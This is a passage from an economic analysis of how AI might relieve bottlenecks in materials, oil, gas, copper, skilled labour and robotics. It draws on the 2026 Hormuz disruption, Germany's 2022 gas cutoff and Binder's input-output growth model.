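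A good measure of the programme would be how many Genesis materials other laboratories have reproduced, and how many companies are paying to test them. Counting papers would be a poor one. Oettl cites a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others, though more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. The study also found that the range of topics shrank by 4.6% and that researchers engaged less with each other's work.

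### Breakthroughs and the record of scale-up

Optimists can reply that averages are the wrong measure, because a single discovery may be enough to remove a bottleneck. Ammonia synthesis is a good example. In the early twentieth century, farmers depended on nitrate from Chile for fertiliser. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that a catalyst could turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The German company BASF then tested about 2,500 catalysts, built reactors that could withstand hot, high-pressure hydrogen, and opened a factory in 1913. Within a few decades the nitrate shortage no longer mattered.

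Lithium iron phosphate batteries spread more slowly. Researchers first reported the compound as a battery material in 1997, but it took more than 20 years to win a large share of the electric-car market. Because it contains no cobalt or nickel, its spread has reduced carmakers' dependence on both metals.

| Technology | First result | First commercial product or large-scale test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
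| Synthetic ammonia | 1909 | 1913 | 4 |
| Lithium-ion battery with a cobalt oxide cathode | 1980 | 1991 | 11 |
| Perovskite solar cell | 2009 | 2024 | 15 |
| High-temperature superconducting magnet for fusion | 1987 | 2021 | 34 |

The table includes only technologies that succeeded, and it does not show how quickly each could have been developed. Some of the delay came from patents, weak demand or a lack of money, and some from researchers trying the wrong things. AI agents could reduce those wrong attempts and help today's equivalents of BASF run thousands of tests in parallel. The ammonia case suggests that four or five years is possible when a company knows what it wants, can pay for it and faces few requirements to prove safety.

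Even at that pace, a material discovered today would leave its first factory around 2031, when manufacturers expect to deliver gas turbines that buyers are reserving now. The first factory would also supply little of the market. If a new product started with 0.1% of sales and doubled its share every two years, it would take about 13 years to reach 10%. Factories can also fail when the material is familiar. The Swedish company Northvolt made established types of lithium-ion cells, but in 2023 its main plant produced less than 1% of its planned capacity, and the company went bankrupt in 2025.

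One breakthrough might also move the shortage elsewhere. Jones calls this a double bottleneck because research in each field has its own weak links, and the economy depends most on the fields that advance slowly. A much better battery would reduce the need for gas plants at peak hours but would still need a transformer to connect to the grid.

Materials that existing factories can use are the best prospect for earlier relief. Sodium-ion batteries, for example, avoid lithium and can use much of the equipment that makes lithium-ion cells. Laboratories could ask AI agents from the start for materials that are made from common elements and that an existing production line could process. This would rule out many of the most exciting candidates, but the rest would have a shorter route to the factory.

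## Oil, gas and metals: interrupted flows and new deposits

A war can cut off a fuel within days, while a new copper mine usually takes more than 15 years to open. Better information could help buyers find other suppliers or use less in a sudden shortage, and over decades it could help geologists find deposits that mining companies have missed.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, ships carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day (mb/d) through the strait, nearly a fifth of world consumption. Traffic stopped in early March 2026. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the loss of crude oil at 13% of normal supply, compared with about 8% in the energy crises of the 1970s. By April the affected Gulf countries were producing 14.4 mb/d less than before the war, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (May 2026).

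Several things eased the oil shortage, and each had its own limit.

| Source of relief | Size | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | About 4 mb/d in March and April | The IEA's record release of 400 million barrels covered only 20 days of lost flow |
| Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea | Up to 5 mb/d of exports | Pipeline capacity and the risk of attack |
| Extra exports from Atlantic countries | 3.5 mb/d | Wells, ports and the type of crude |
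| Lower consumption | 5 mb/d in the second quarter | Airlines and chemical plants had to cut back |
| The June ceasefire | Gulf exports reached 20 mb/d in early July | Fighting resumed |

The consumption figure comes from Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), and the others come from the IEA and the BIS. The figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the relief. A rough balance for April is more useful. World supply was 12.8 mb/d lower than in February. Buyers took about 4 mb/d from storage and used about 5 mb/d less than a year earlier. Most of the remaining 4 mb/d was probably surplus oil that had been going into storage before the war.

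Diplomacy moved more oil than any other measure. Al-Monitor's *Oil falls below $74 as Hormuz traffic recovers after Iran war* (2026) reports that Brent crude fell to $73.81 a barrel after the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in mid-June. That was close to its pre-war price. The agreement then broke down. The August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) records that Gulf exports dropped from 20 mb/d at the start of July to around 12 mb/d later that month, and crude went back above $100. This drop of 8 mb/d was twice what buyers had been taking from storage in the spring.

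Gulf oil exports partly recovered in the autumn without a settlement. By October, exporters were selling 18.4 mb/d, 26% less than before the war, although ship traffic through the strait was still about 65% below normal (Schuler, 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). Some tankers crossed with their tracking signals switched off to avoid attack (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*). By then the world had used up 462 million barrels of its stocks, according to IEA figures cited in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026). Shipping remains dangerous, and on 2 December Brent stood at $96 after five tankers had struck mines in two days (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact*).

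### Gas and helium

The closure also cut off almost 20% of the world's LNG, or about 10 billion cubic metres (bcm) a month, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q2-2026* (2026). Baird Maritime's *High prices choke off global demand for natural gas in 2026* (2026) reports that prices in Asia averaged $17.50 per million British thermal units in the second quarter, 45% more than a year earlier. Asian countries burned more coal and made less fertiliser, and their gas use fell by an estimated 4% from March to May, according to slides from the IEA (2026).

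New export plants in North America, Africa and Australia replaced much of the missing gas. Companies had decided to build them years earlier, for other reasons. The IEA's *Global demand for natural gas expected to contract this year* (2026) forecast that world LNG supply in 2026 would match its 2025 level if the strait reopened fully by early autumn, even though output from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had fallen by almost 80% between March and June.

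Paperwork held back a small part of the supply. In March and April the American government allowed two LNG plants to export a combined 5.4 bcm more a year. If both plants could use the whole allowance at once, they would replace about 0.45 bcm a month, less than 5% of the loss. The approvals made that gas available within weeks, but only because the plants already existed.

Attacks destroyed 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity, and the BIS expects full recovery to take up to five years. The compressors in LNG plants need gas turbines, so Qatar has to compete for turbines with the power companies and data centres already in the queue.

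Qatar's helium, about 30% of the world's supply, could not get out either. Chipmakers could use neon, another unreactive gas, but a physicist interviewed in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) thought it might cost 10,000 times as much. The United States once kept a national helium reserve but finished selling it in 2024. Alexa St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026) reports that Russia restricted its own helium exports in April.

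Asian chipmakers found other sources of helium, and by July the United States had become the main supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Nippon Sanso, a Japanese gas company, raised its helium prices by more than 30% (Chiang 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). Epoch AI had expected chipmakers to outbid other users because of their high profits. Other users probably went without, so the chipmakers' success in finding helium is weak evidence about the total supply.

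### Routing, trading and refining

Oil companies already use AI and older optimisation software to plan voyages, trade cargoes and run refineries. A few rough calculations suggest how much could be gained from better software in a crisis like this one. They illustrate the possible scale and do not measure what AI contributed in 2026.

The world's ships burn roughly 5 mb/d of fuel. If better routes and speeds saved 5% of that, they would save 0.25 mb/d, or less than 2% of the Gulf output missing in April. Software already plans many ships' routes around the weather, so the real gain would be smaller.

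Trading software can help a buyer learn sooner which cargoes are available. Kpler, a data company whose figures the IEA uses, tracks tankers by satellite and estimates what they carry. A Japanese refiner with that information might secure a Brazilian cargo before a Korean refiner does. The total supply of oil would not change, but refiners would get more out of it if each cargo went to the refinery best able to use it.

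Refining offers more room for improvement. Many Asian refineries work best with the heavy, sulphur-rich crude that the Gulf produces, and few countries elsewhere sell it. When such a refinery has to use lighter crude, its engineers must work out a new blend, new temperatures and a new mix of products. Refiners have done this since the 1950s with linear programming, a method of finding the best mix under a set of limits. Specialised AI can then help run the plant. Since 2024 the Japanese refiner ENEOS has let an AI system control a crude-processing unit at its Kawasaki refinery, including when the plant changes from one crude to another.

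If better planning let refineries worldwide turn one more percentage point of their crude into diesel, they would make about 0.8 mb/d more, based on the 81 mb/d or so they processed in July. That is more than half of the 1.3 mb/d fall in diesel exports from Russia, the Middle East and Asia. Diesel was the tightest market, and in November its European price was still about 77% above the pre-war level. But record margins already gave refiners a strong reason to make as much diesel as their equipment allowed, so a full percentage point is probably too optimistic. A language-model agent could help most at refineries with few planning engineers, by preparing data and evaluating many more possible crudes.

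### Why a small shortage can cost a lot

In the first months of a shortage, companies have to use the equipment they already own. A diesel truck cannot run on coal, and a gas-fired glass furnace may crack if it cools. The elasticity of substitution σ between energy and other inputs is therefore very low at first.

Suppose energy makes up a share s = 4% of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 10%. The simplest estimate multiplies the two, which gives a loss of 0.4% of output. This is right for a very small cut, because the price of energy then measures what the last unit was worth. With the production function from the discussion of scarce inputs, output becomes

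Y′/Y = (s·0.9^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The same function gives the new price of energy, as a multiple of the old one.

| Assumption | Fall in output | Price of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-share rule | 0.4% | Unchanged |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.7 times |
| σ = 0.04 | 1.6% | 9.4 times |
| σ = 0 | 10% | No upper limit within the model |

Users give up the least valuable uses of energy first. As the cut deepens, they give up more valuable uses, so the loss grows faster than the cost-share rule predicts. At σ = 0, a 10% cut in energy reduces total output by 10%.

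We can check these assumptions by comparing the price column with 2026 prices. World oil use fell by about 5% in the second quarter, which implies a price rise of about 63% if σ = 0.1. Crude averaged $120 in April, about 67% more than before the war. The match is partly luck, because prices fell sharply in June on hopes of peace. If the average for the quarter was nearer $100, σ would be about 0.15. Crude is also only part of what drivers pay for fuel. Even so, the evidence fits a value around 0.1 much better than 0.04, at least for the world oil market over several months.

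If AI raised σ from 0.04 to 0.1 during a 10% energy cut, by helping firms find ways to do without the lost energy, it would save 0.9% of output. That could be about $40 billion a year for an economy the size of Germany's. This would require neither a forecast of the closure nor new oil. It is unclear how much of that flexibility firms lack because they don't know their options, and how much because they don't have the equipment.

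### Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022

Germany tested this on a large scale. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports, and in the spring of 2022 Germans debated whether to stop buying it. Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and seven co-authors published *What if?* that March. They estimated that losing all Russian energy would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of GDP, and their calculations included a σ as low as 0.04.

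Others expected much worse. The economist Tom Krebs estimated losses of 3–8% of GDP from stopped production alone, and further losses from weaker demand. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst economic crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

The German government did not stop the imports, but Russia cut deliveries from June and stopped flows through the main pipeline at the end of August. Over the following winter Germany used about a fifth less gas than usual, and its industry used about a quarter less. GDP fell by less than 1% in 2023. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reviewed the episode in *The Power of Substitution* (2023) and concluded that the economy had adjusted much as the more optimistic models implied. Production in energy-intensive industries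 fell steeply, while industrial production as a whole barely changed.

Ammonia explains much of the difference. Making it takes a lot of gas, but companies can ship it from countries where gas is cheap. German chemical companies closed some of their ammonia plants and imported it instead, so the factories that used it could keep running. In 2022, Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller of the Halle Institute for Economic Research looked for such products and found that German manufacturers could save about a quarter of their gas by importing a small group of goods, at a cost of less than 3% of their sales.

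An AI agent could do that kind of analysis for a single company, checking thousands of components to find which ones the company could buy abroad. Most firms don't have a team of economists to do this. Language models could plausibly help in this way during a sudden shortage, and the German case suggests the gains could be worth several tenths of a per cent of GDP if they arrived in the first months.

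Germany also removed a regulatory delay in May 2022, when parliament passed a law that let LNG terminals skip the usual environmental impact assessment. Builders finished the jetty at Wilhelmshaven in about 200 days, and a ship that could turn LNG back into gas started work there in December. Such ships take years to build, but Germany could rent an existing one.

Germany is an incomplete test for several reasons. Russia's cut came months later than the one Bachmann and co-authors had modelled, which gave Germany time to fill its gas stores. The winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to protect households and firms. Some of the chemical plants that closed have never reopened.

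Germany could also buy supplies that other countries then had to do without. Europe outbid poorer countries for LNG in 2022, and Pakistan and Bangladesh suffered blackouts. In a worldwide shortage, as in 2026, countries cannot all make up the shortfall with imports. The elasticity is therefore lower for the whole world than for a rich country acting alone, and an AI tool that finds alternative suppliers is worth less to the world than to its first users.

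### Substitution over decades

Given time, economies get much better at saving energy. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson studied American data from 1949 onwards and found almost no substitution between fossil energy and other inputs from one year to the next. But when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, energy-saving technology began to improve much faster. Companies redesigned cars, boilers and factories, and over decades the economy became able to produce far more from each barrel.

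Technology that saves labour and capital improved more slowly in the same period, which suggests that work on fuel economy drew engineers away from other research. AI agents could ease that trade-off by adding to the total amount of research. If they also shortened the time between a price shock and a better engine, the long-run adjustment could come sooner, although owners would still replace their old engines only gradually.

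The Hormuz crisis may set off a similar change. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) describes an IEA scenario in which shipping through the strait stays dangerous and the need for oil through it falls from 20 mb/d before the war to 8.5 mb/d in 2030 and less than 2 mb/d by 2035. The IEA does not present this as a forecast. If it came true, buyers and producers would take about nine years to end almost all of their reliance on the strait, which they could not do in the spring of 2026.

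### From a copper deposit to a mine

In 2026, Gulf producers had plenty of oil that they could not ship. Copper supply has a different problem, because mining companies are finding fewer large deposits of a metal that grids, motors and data centres all need. S&P Global counted 239 major copper discoveries between 1990 and 2023, only 14 of them in the last ten years of that period.

The durations below are rough judgements for a large copper mine. Some stages overlap, and many projects stop for years when the copper price falls.

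| Stage | Rough time | What happens | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | 1–3 years | Geologists study maps, old records and surveys | Read records, rank targets |
| Discovery drilling | 1–5 years | Crews drill, and most targets fail | Choose the next hole |
| Measuring the deposit | 3–6 years | Hundreds of holes show its size and grade | Reduce the number of holes |
| Engineering studies | 2–5 years | Engineers design the mine and estimate its cost | Draft and compare designs |
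| Permits, finance and local consent | 2–10 years | Officials, lenders and residents decide | Prepare documents |
| Construction | 2–4 years | Builders dig shafts and erect a processing plant | Improve schedules |
| Reaching full output | 1–3 years | Operators fix problems | Adjust settings |

The IEA's 2021 report on critical minerals found that major mines took more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Further exploration and engineering studies took about 12 of those years, and planning and building the mine took about four. The 16 years exclude the search that leads to a discovery. In the United States, the average time from discovery to production is 29 years, according to S&P Global. Resolution Copper in Arizona, one of the world's largest known copper deposits, had still not produced any copper 30 years after its discovery in 1995. Its owners know where the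 copper is, but the Apache people who hold the site sacred have fought the mine in court.

Much of these 12 years is spent drilling, and some is spent waiting for a higher copper price or an owner with more money, so the period contains less information work for AI to speed up than it first appears to. Suppose crews need five years to measure a deposit, and AI lets them stop after half as many holes. If that halves the time, a 16-year project would take 13.5 years, and a deposit discovered in 2026 would open in about 2040 instead of 2042.

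A rich deposit and a willing government can save more time than that. Ivanhoe Mines found the Kakula deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo in early 2016 and was producing copper there by May 2021. The company had already been exploring the adjacent area for years, so it knew the geology and had people on site.

### AI-guided exploration

KoBold Metals, a Californian company, is the best-known user of AI in mineral exploration. It collects old maps, drilling records and measurements of magnetism and gravity, some of them on paper in government archives. Language models help with this step by extracting rock descriptions from scanned reports. Specialised models do most of the remaining work. They generate many possible versions of the rock underground that all fit the data, and geologists drill where the versions differ most, because a hole there will rule out the largest number of them.

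Suppose a deposit has a 20% chance of being good enough for a mine. A mine would earn $500 million on a good deposit and lose $200 million on a bad one. A company that had to decide now would expect to lose $60 million by building (0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 200), so it would not build. If drilling could first show whether the deposit was good, the company would build only if it was, and could expect to earn $100 million (0.2 × 500). Drilling is therefore worth up to $100 million, and a method that gives the same answer with fewer holes saves money and time.

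KoBold's main project is Mingomba, in Zambia's copper belt. The company bought into it in 2022 and said in early 2024 that its drilling confirmed an exceptionally large and rich deposit. The previous owners had already estimated 247 million tonnes of ore there, averaging 3.6% copper, so AI did not discover Mingomba, though news reports often say it did. KoBold contributed a better picture of the deposit and the confidence to invest in it. The company plans to produce about 300,000 tonnes of copper a year from the early 2030s, which would be 1.3% of the world's current mine output.

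The grade matters as much as the tonnage. For each tonne of copper, before losses, a mine must dig up and crush about 28 tonnes of ore at a grade of 3.6%, compared with 167 tonnes at 0.6%, which is closer to the grade at large mines today. A rich deposit therefore needs far fewer mills and trucks and much less power for the same output, although deep shafts like Mingomba's are expensive. Good information can replace heavy equipment quite directly in exploration, which is rare among the tasks that AI might do for the energy and metals industries.

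Zanskar, a start-up in Utah, uses specialised models to look for geothermal energy. Natural reservoirs of hot water can supply power day and night, but many have no hot springs or other signs on the surface. In 2024 the company bought a struggling geothermal plant in New Mexico and used its models to choose where to drill a new well. It says the result is the most productive pumped geothermal well in the United States. In late 2025 it announced that it had discovered a hidden reservoir in Nevada, called Big Blind, where test wells reached temperatures of about 120°C less than a kilometre down. Zanskar describes it as the first commercially promising hidden system the industry has found in more than 30 years, and hopes to have a power plant there within three to five years.

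Big Blind is stronger evidence of discovery than Mingomba, because nobody knew about it beforehand and drilling confirmed the prediction. Generating power there will still require a turbine, a grid connection and a reservoir that can deliver enough water for decades without cooling. The United States Geological Survey estimated in 2008 that undiscovered reservoirs of this kind in the American West could support about 30 GW of power plants. Finding a third of that capacity would add about 10 GW of steady supply, a useful amount compared with the 50 to 60 GW of gas turbines that the leading manufacturers make each year.

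Both companies have published their successes more prominently than their dry holes. The fairest measure would compare the share of all their drilled targets that led to a deposit worth developing with the share experienced geologists achieved using the same data and budget. If 1% of targets succeed, a company has to test about 100 to find one such deposit. Doubling the rate to 2% would cut that to about 50, saving $250 million per discovery at $5 million per target. Companies could then afford to explore more, but each discovery would still need the engineering, permits and construction in the table.

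### Ore processing and recycling

Existing mines can increase production much sooner. A processing plant grinds the ore and floats the copper minerals off in a froth, and its output is

copper = ore processed × grade × share recovered

Freeport-McMoRan trained a specialised model on three years of plant data from its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona. The model recommended settings for different types of ore, and within months the plant was processing about 10% more ore with the same equipment, which relieved a physical bottleneck. Freeport and its consultants at McKinsey, who sell such projects, estimated that the same approach across the company's mines in the Americas could yield as much copper as a new processing plant costing $1.5–2 billion.

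Recovering more of the copper in the ore would help too. Plants of this kind produce about four fifths of the world's 23 million tonnes of mined copper. If they all raised their recovery from 88% to 89%, they would produce about 200,000 more tonnes a year, two thirds of what KoBold plans for Mingomba. They could do it in a few years, without a new shaft or permit. Freeport also gets about 90,000 tonnes a year from old heaps of ore it once considered exhausted. It covers the heaps to keep in heat and uses data to decide where to add more acid.

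The software at Bagdad needed a team of data scientists, metallurgists and operators who could work together for months. Small mines rarely have such teams, so they could gain a lot from coding agents.

AI also improves recycling, mostly through cameras and sensors that recognise materials. Sortera, an American company, uses X-rays and specialised models to separate shredded aluminium into different alloys, so manufacturers can reuse it in demanding parts instead of melting it into a low-grade mixture. Copper recyclers can use similar machines to recover more wire from electronic waste. But most copper stays inside buildings, cables and motors for decades. The world used about 12 million tonnes of refined copper a year in the mid-1990s and uses about 27 million now, so recovering all the copper in 30-year-old products would meet less than half of today's demand.

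## Physical labour, robots and self-expanding industry

Mines, transmission lines and battery factories all need electricians, and American employers can't find enough of them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) describes acute shortages of construction, installation and repair workers. The shortages are especially severe in the electrical trades because data-centre builders are hiring the same people. Language models can't do this work, but they might help people do it faster or help robots take it over.

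### How large the labour shortage is

*Data Center Rush Worsens Shortages of Power, Grid Workers* (Rochas, 2026) cites a government forecast of 81,000 job openings a year for electricians and 10,700 for power-line installers until 2034. Many of these openings replace people who retire or change jobs, so the trades are growing more slowly than the number of openings suggests. A better sign of a shortage is that 59% of utility employers had difficulty hiring line workers in 2024.

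Forecasts of the total gap vary widely. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030. Goldman's July 2025 estimate was about 507,000. Both estimates include 207,000 transmission and distribution workers, whose jobs take three to four years to learn.

Some employers are already bidding against each other for workers. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, are leaving for data-centre sites that pay at least three times as much. Such pay may eventually attract trainees, but for now it mostly draws electricians away from other projects. Across American construction, average hourly pay rose only 4.8% in the year to April 2026, so the worst shortages are probably limited to certain trades and places. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector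 Last Year* reports that the American energy workforce shrank by about 1% in 2025, and that solar accounted for most of the jobs lost in power generation. Only transmission, distribution and storage added jobs.

Other countries have similar problems. About 60% of companies in an IEA survey reported labour shortages. In advanced economies, the energy industry has 2.4 workers near retirement for each worker under 25. The IEA estimates that training enough people to keep the shortage from growing by 2030 would cost about $2.6 billion a year worldwide. That is less than 0.4% of what the largest cloud and data-centre companies plan to spend in 2026. The industries that need the workers could easily pay for this training, but many trainees cannot afford the fees and lost wages.

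Training apprentices faster could help as much as adding places. According to Power Magazine, Goldman says American grid companies need 65,000 active apprenticeships, up from 45,000 in 2024. If an apprenticeship takes four years and nobody drops out, 45,000 places produce 11,250 qualified workers a year and 65,000 produce 16,250. Cutting training to three years would let the existing 45,000 places produce 15,000 a year. An AI tutor could help apprentices learn the theory sooner, but many licences require a fixed number of hours of supervised work, so regulators would also have to change the rules. The IEA finds that companies' current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for manual technical workers.

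### AI that directs human workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to raise the output of manual workers before robots replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, describes workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI system watches and advises each of them. The system would also coordinate everyone on a project and change the plan as work progressed. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold.

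| Factor | Their estimate | Their support for it | A more cautious guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average | 1.3× |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | 1.2× |
| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers change jobs | 1.3× |
| Combined | About 10× | The factors multiplied together and rounded | About 2× |

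The estimate for individual workers is near the top of what studies support. A 1990 review by John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in the simplest jobs and 32% in jobs of medium complexity. A worker two standard deviations above average produces about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as a typical colleague. Some of that advantage comes from strength and practice, which an earpiece cannot supply, but good instructions can still help. In a test at General Electric, a technician wired a wind turbine's control box 34% faster on first using a headset that displayed the instructions over the work. The test involved only one person and one task, and the headset did not use a language model.

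The threefold gain from better organisation looks too high. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Management, research, information technology and education explain only about a third of the spread between plants. If AI closed that third of the gap, the average plant's output would rise by about 17%. In an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Indian textile mills made the same gain in the first year after consultants improved their management. Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gap may partly reflect how much machinery each firm owns, which AI advice would not change.

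Davidson and Hadshar offer little evidence for the last factor beyond the number of office workers who might switch. Those workers would need training, and twice as many people with the same number of cranes would not do twice the work. If labour earns two thirds of income and the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is 1, doubling the workforce raises output by about 60%. With a lower elasticity, the gain is smaller. The factors also overlap, since some firms are productive partly because they hire better workers.

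Even a doubling of output per worker would relieve most of today's labour shortages. This might be easiest to achieve on badly run sites. If nuclear construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their hours, as the interviews from the 1980s suggested, cutting that to 50% would double their productive time. An AI system that tracked materials and kept crews out of each other's way could plausibly achieve part of this with today's technology. However, workers would have to accept the monitoring, and faster crews would still have to wait for equipment such as transformers.

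### How a robot uses a language model

A language model can break an instruction such as "put the panel on the frame" into steps, but large models are too slow to steer a hand. Robot makers therefore combine them with faster models. For example, the American company Figure introduced a system called Helix for its humanoid robots in 2025. In Helix, a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. It passes the result to a much smaller network, which adjusts the robot's arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second.

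Engineers train the movement model on recordings of people operating robots remotely. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that the same training methods are behind recent progress in language, and that robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But while the internet contains vast amounts of text, it has very few recordings of the forces an electrician's fingers apply, so companies have to collect such data themselves, which is expensive. Better language models will therefore improve a robot's planning sooner than its ability to handle objects.

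### Robots on building sites and in factories

Solar farms suit robots because crews repeat a few actions hundreds of thousands of times on open ground. *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026) describes a developer's use of Terafab V2, an automated construction system, on part of its site. The system combines an on-site assembly line with vehicles that carry finished sections into place. *AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale PV construction* (2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer's robot is helping to build a solar plant in Algeria. *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction* (Ojha, 2026) reports that Burns & McDonnell, a large American contractor, agreed in August to deploy solar-construction robots from the start-up Gritt. Equipment suppliers are also entering the market. *TrinaTracker launches Buildex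 and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (Renewable Energy Magazine, 2026) covers a panel-installing robot from a subsidiary of Trinasolar, a major panel manufacturer.

These projects show that customers will use the robots commercially, but they don't show how much labour the robots save. The power company AES said in 2024 that its Maximo robot could cut the time and cost of installing panels by as much as half. A 457 MW solar farm would need about 760,000 panels rated at 600 watts each. Ten robots, each fitting one panel a minute for ten hours a day, would install them in about four months. Crews would still have to drive the posts, dig trenches and connect the wiring. If fitting panels took a quarter of all labour hours and robots halved that, total labour would fall by an eighth.

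American employers also face worse labour shortages outside solar panel installation. A robot that lifts panels reduces the need for general labourers, but the grid still needs electricians and line workers. Robots for those trades are less advanced and often need an operator. Since 2024 the Japanese railway company JR West has used a two-armed robot on a crane to maintain overhead lines. An operator in the truck sees through its cameras and controls its arms, so the job is safer and less strenuous but still requires a skilled worker.

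Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Robots that adapt to what they see are newer and much less common. The robotics company Figure says its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly 72 parts an hour. The company aimed for them to place at least 99% of the parts correctly.

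That target allows about 0.7 misplaced parts per robot per hour. A technician watching ten robots might have to correct a mistake every eight minutes, which is manageable if each correction takes a minute but impossible if it takes ten. An error rate that sounds low can therefore determine whether a robot saves any labour. Mistakes are more serious in energy work than in loading a car-body fixture, because a badly connected cable may start a fire months later.

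### Robots that pay for themselves in six weeks

Binder considers what would happen once there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems are not close to this. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night.

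The $30,000 price assumes production on the scale of the car industry. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), which sets out Binder's method in detail, puts the price of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. Less capable robots would also take much longer to pay for themselves. If a robot works 16 hours a day at half a person's speed, and a technician who costs $45 an hour looks after five of them, each robot saves $6 an hour. Before repairs and electricity, it pays for itself in about ten months at $30,000 and in almost three years at $100,000.

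Many companies would still buy robots on those terms. But the payback time covers only what one buyer gains at today's prices. It does not show how fast the whole economy could expand, because robot makers need motors, motor makers need copper wire, and every factory needs electricity. Binder uses input-output tables to account for these connections.

### Binder's maximum growth rate

Every five years, the American government surveys what businesses buy and from whom. The resulting 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder's detailed calculation uses the 398 listed as both an industry and a product. The aluminium entry, for example, gives the value of electricity, ore and machining that smelters use for each dollar of output. Other tables give the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

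A simplified economy with one product shows how a growth rate follows. Suppose that producing $1 of goods a year uses up $0.50 of goods, wears out $0.10 of equipment and requires $0.80 of equipment in total. If nobody consumes anything, $0.40 remains to buy new equipment, and the economy grows by

g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.5 a year

At that rate, output doubles in about 1.4 years. The real calculation has the same form but balances every product at once:

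x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each industry's output, A the goods it uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. In Binder's version, that mix contains far more machinery and metal production than today's American economy.

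Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need workers, and industry cannot produce workers. Binder removes this limit by adding two industries, one that makes robots and one that provides computing. Every other industry buys robots and computing instead of employing workers.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment works its current hours | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
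| Factories run at emergency capacity | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency capacity, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, but equipment never stops | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency capacity, mining costs and delays, and people consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The price of robots makes little difference to these results. If both the robots and the computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy still doubles in just over two years at current working hours. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of about a year, based partly on the ratio of what American factories produce to the value of their equipment. Their estimate only weakly confirms Binder's, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

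### Four years to double electricity

The growth rates in the table apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder estimates that growth would be slower during the transition, with electricity generation taking about four years to double even if AGI arrived today, and about two more to double again.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) divides the economy into 71 sectors and lets a planner choose how much each one invests, without reducing anyone's current consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months because the country can redirect other resources to them. Utilities, which include electricity, take 4.3 years to double their production at current working hours because they are already large and need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Running every plant around the clock would cut this to 2.4 years, but realistic saving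 rates and construction delays bring it back to four or five.

Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. That would be extraordinary for the United States, but China came close when its electricity generation roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, with human workers and much less automation. China was then investing a very large share of its income and had plenty of workers to move into construction. Binder's robots would give a rich country a similar supply of labour.

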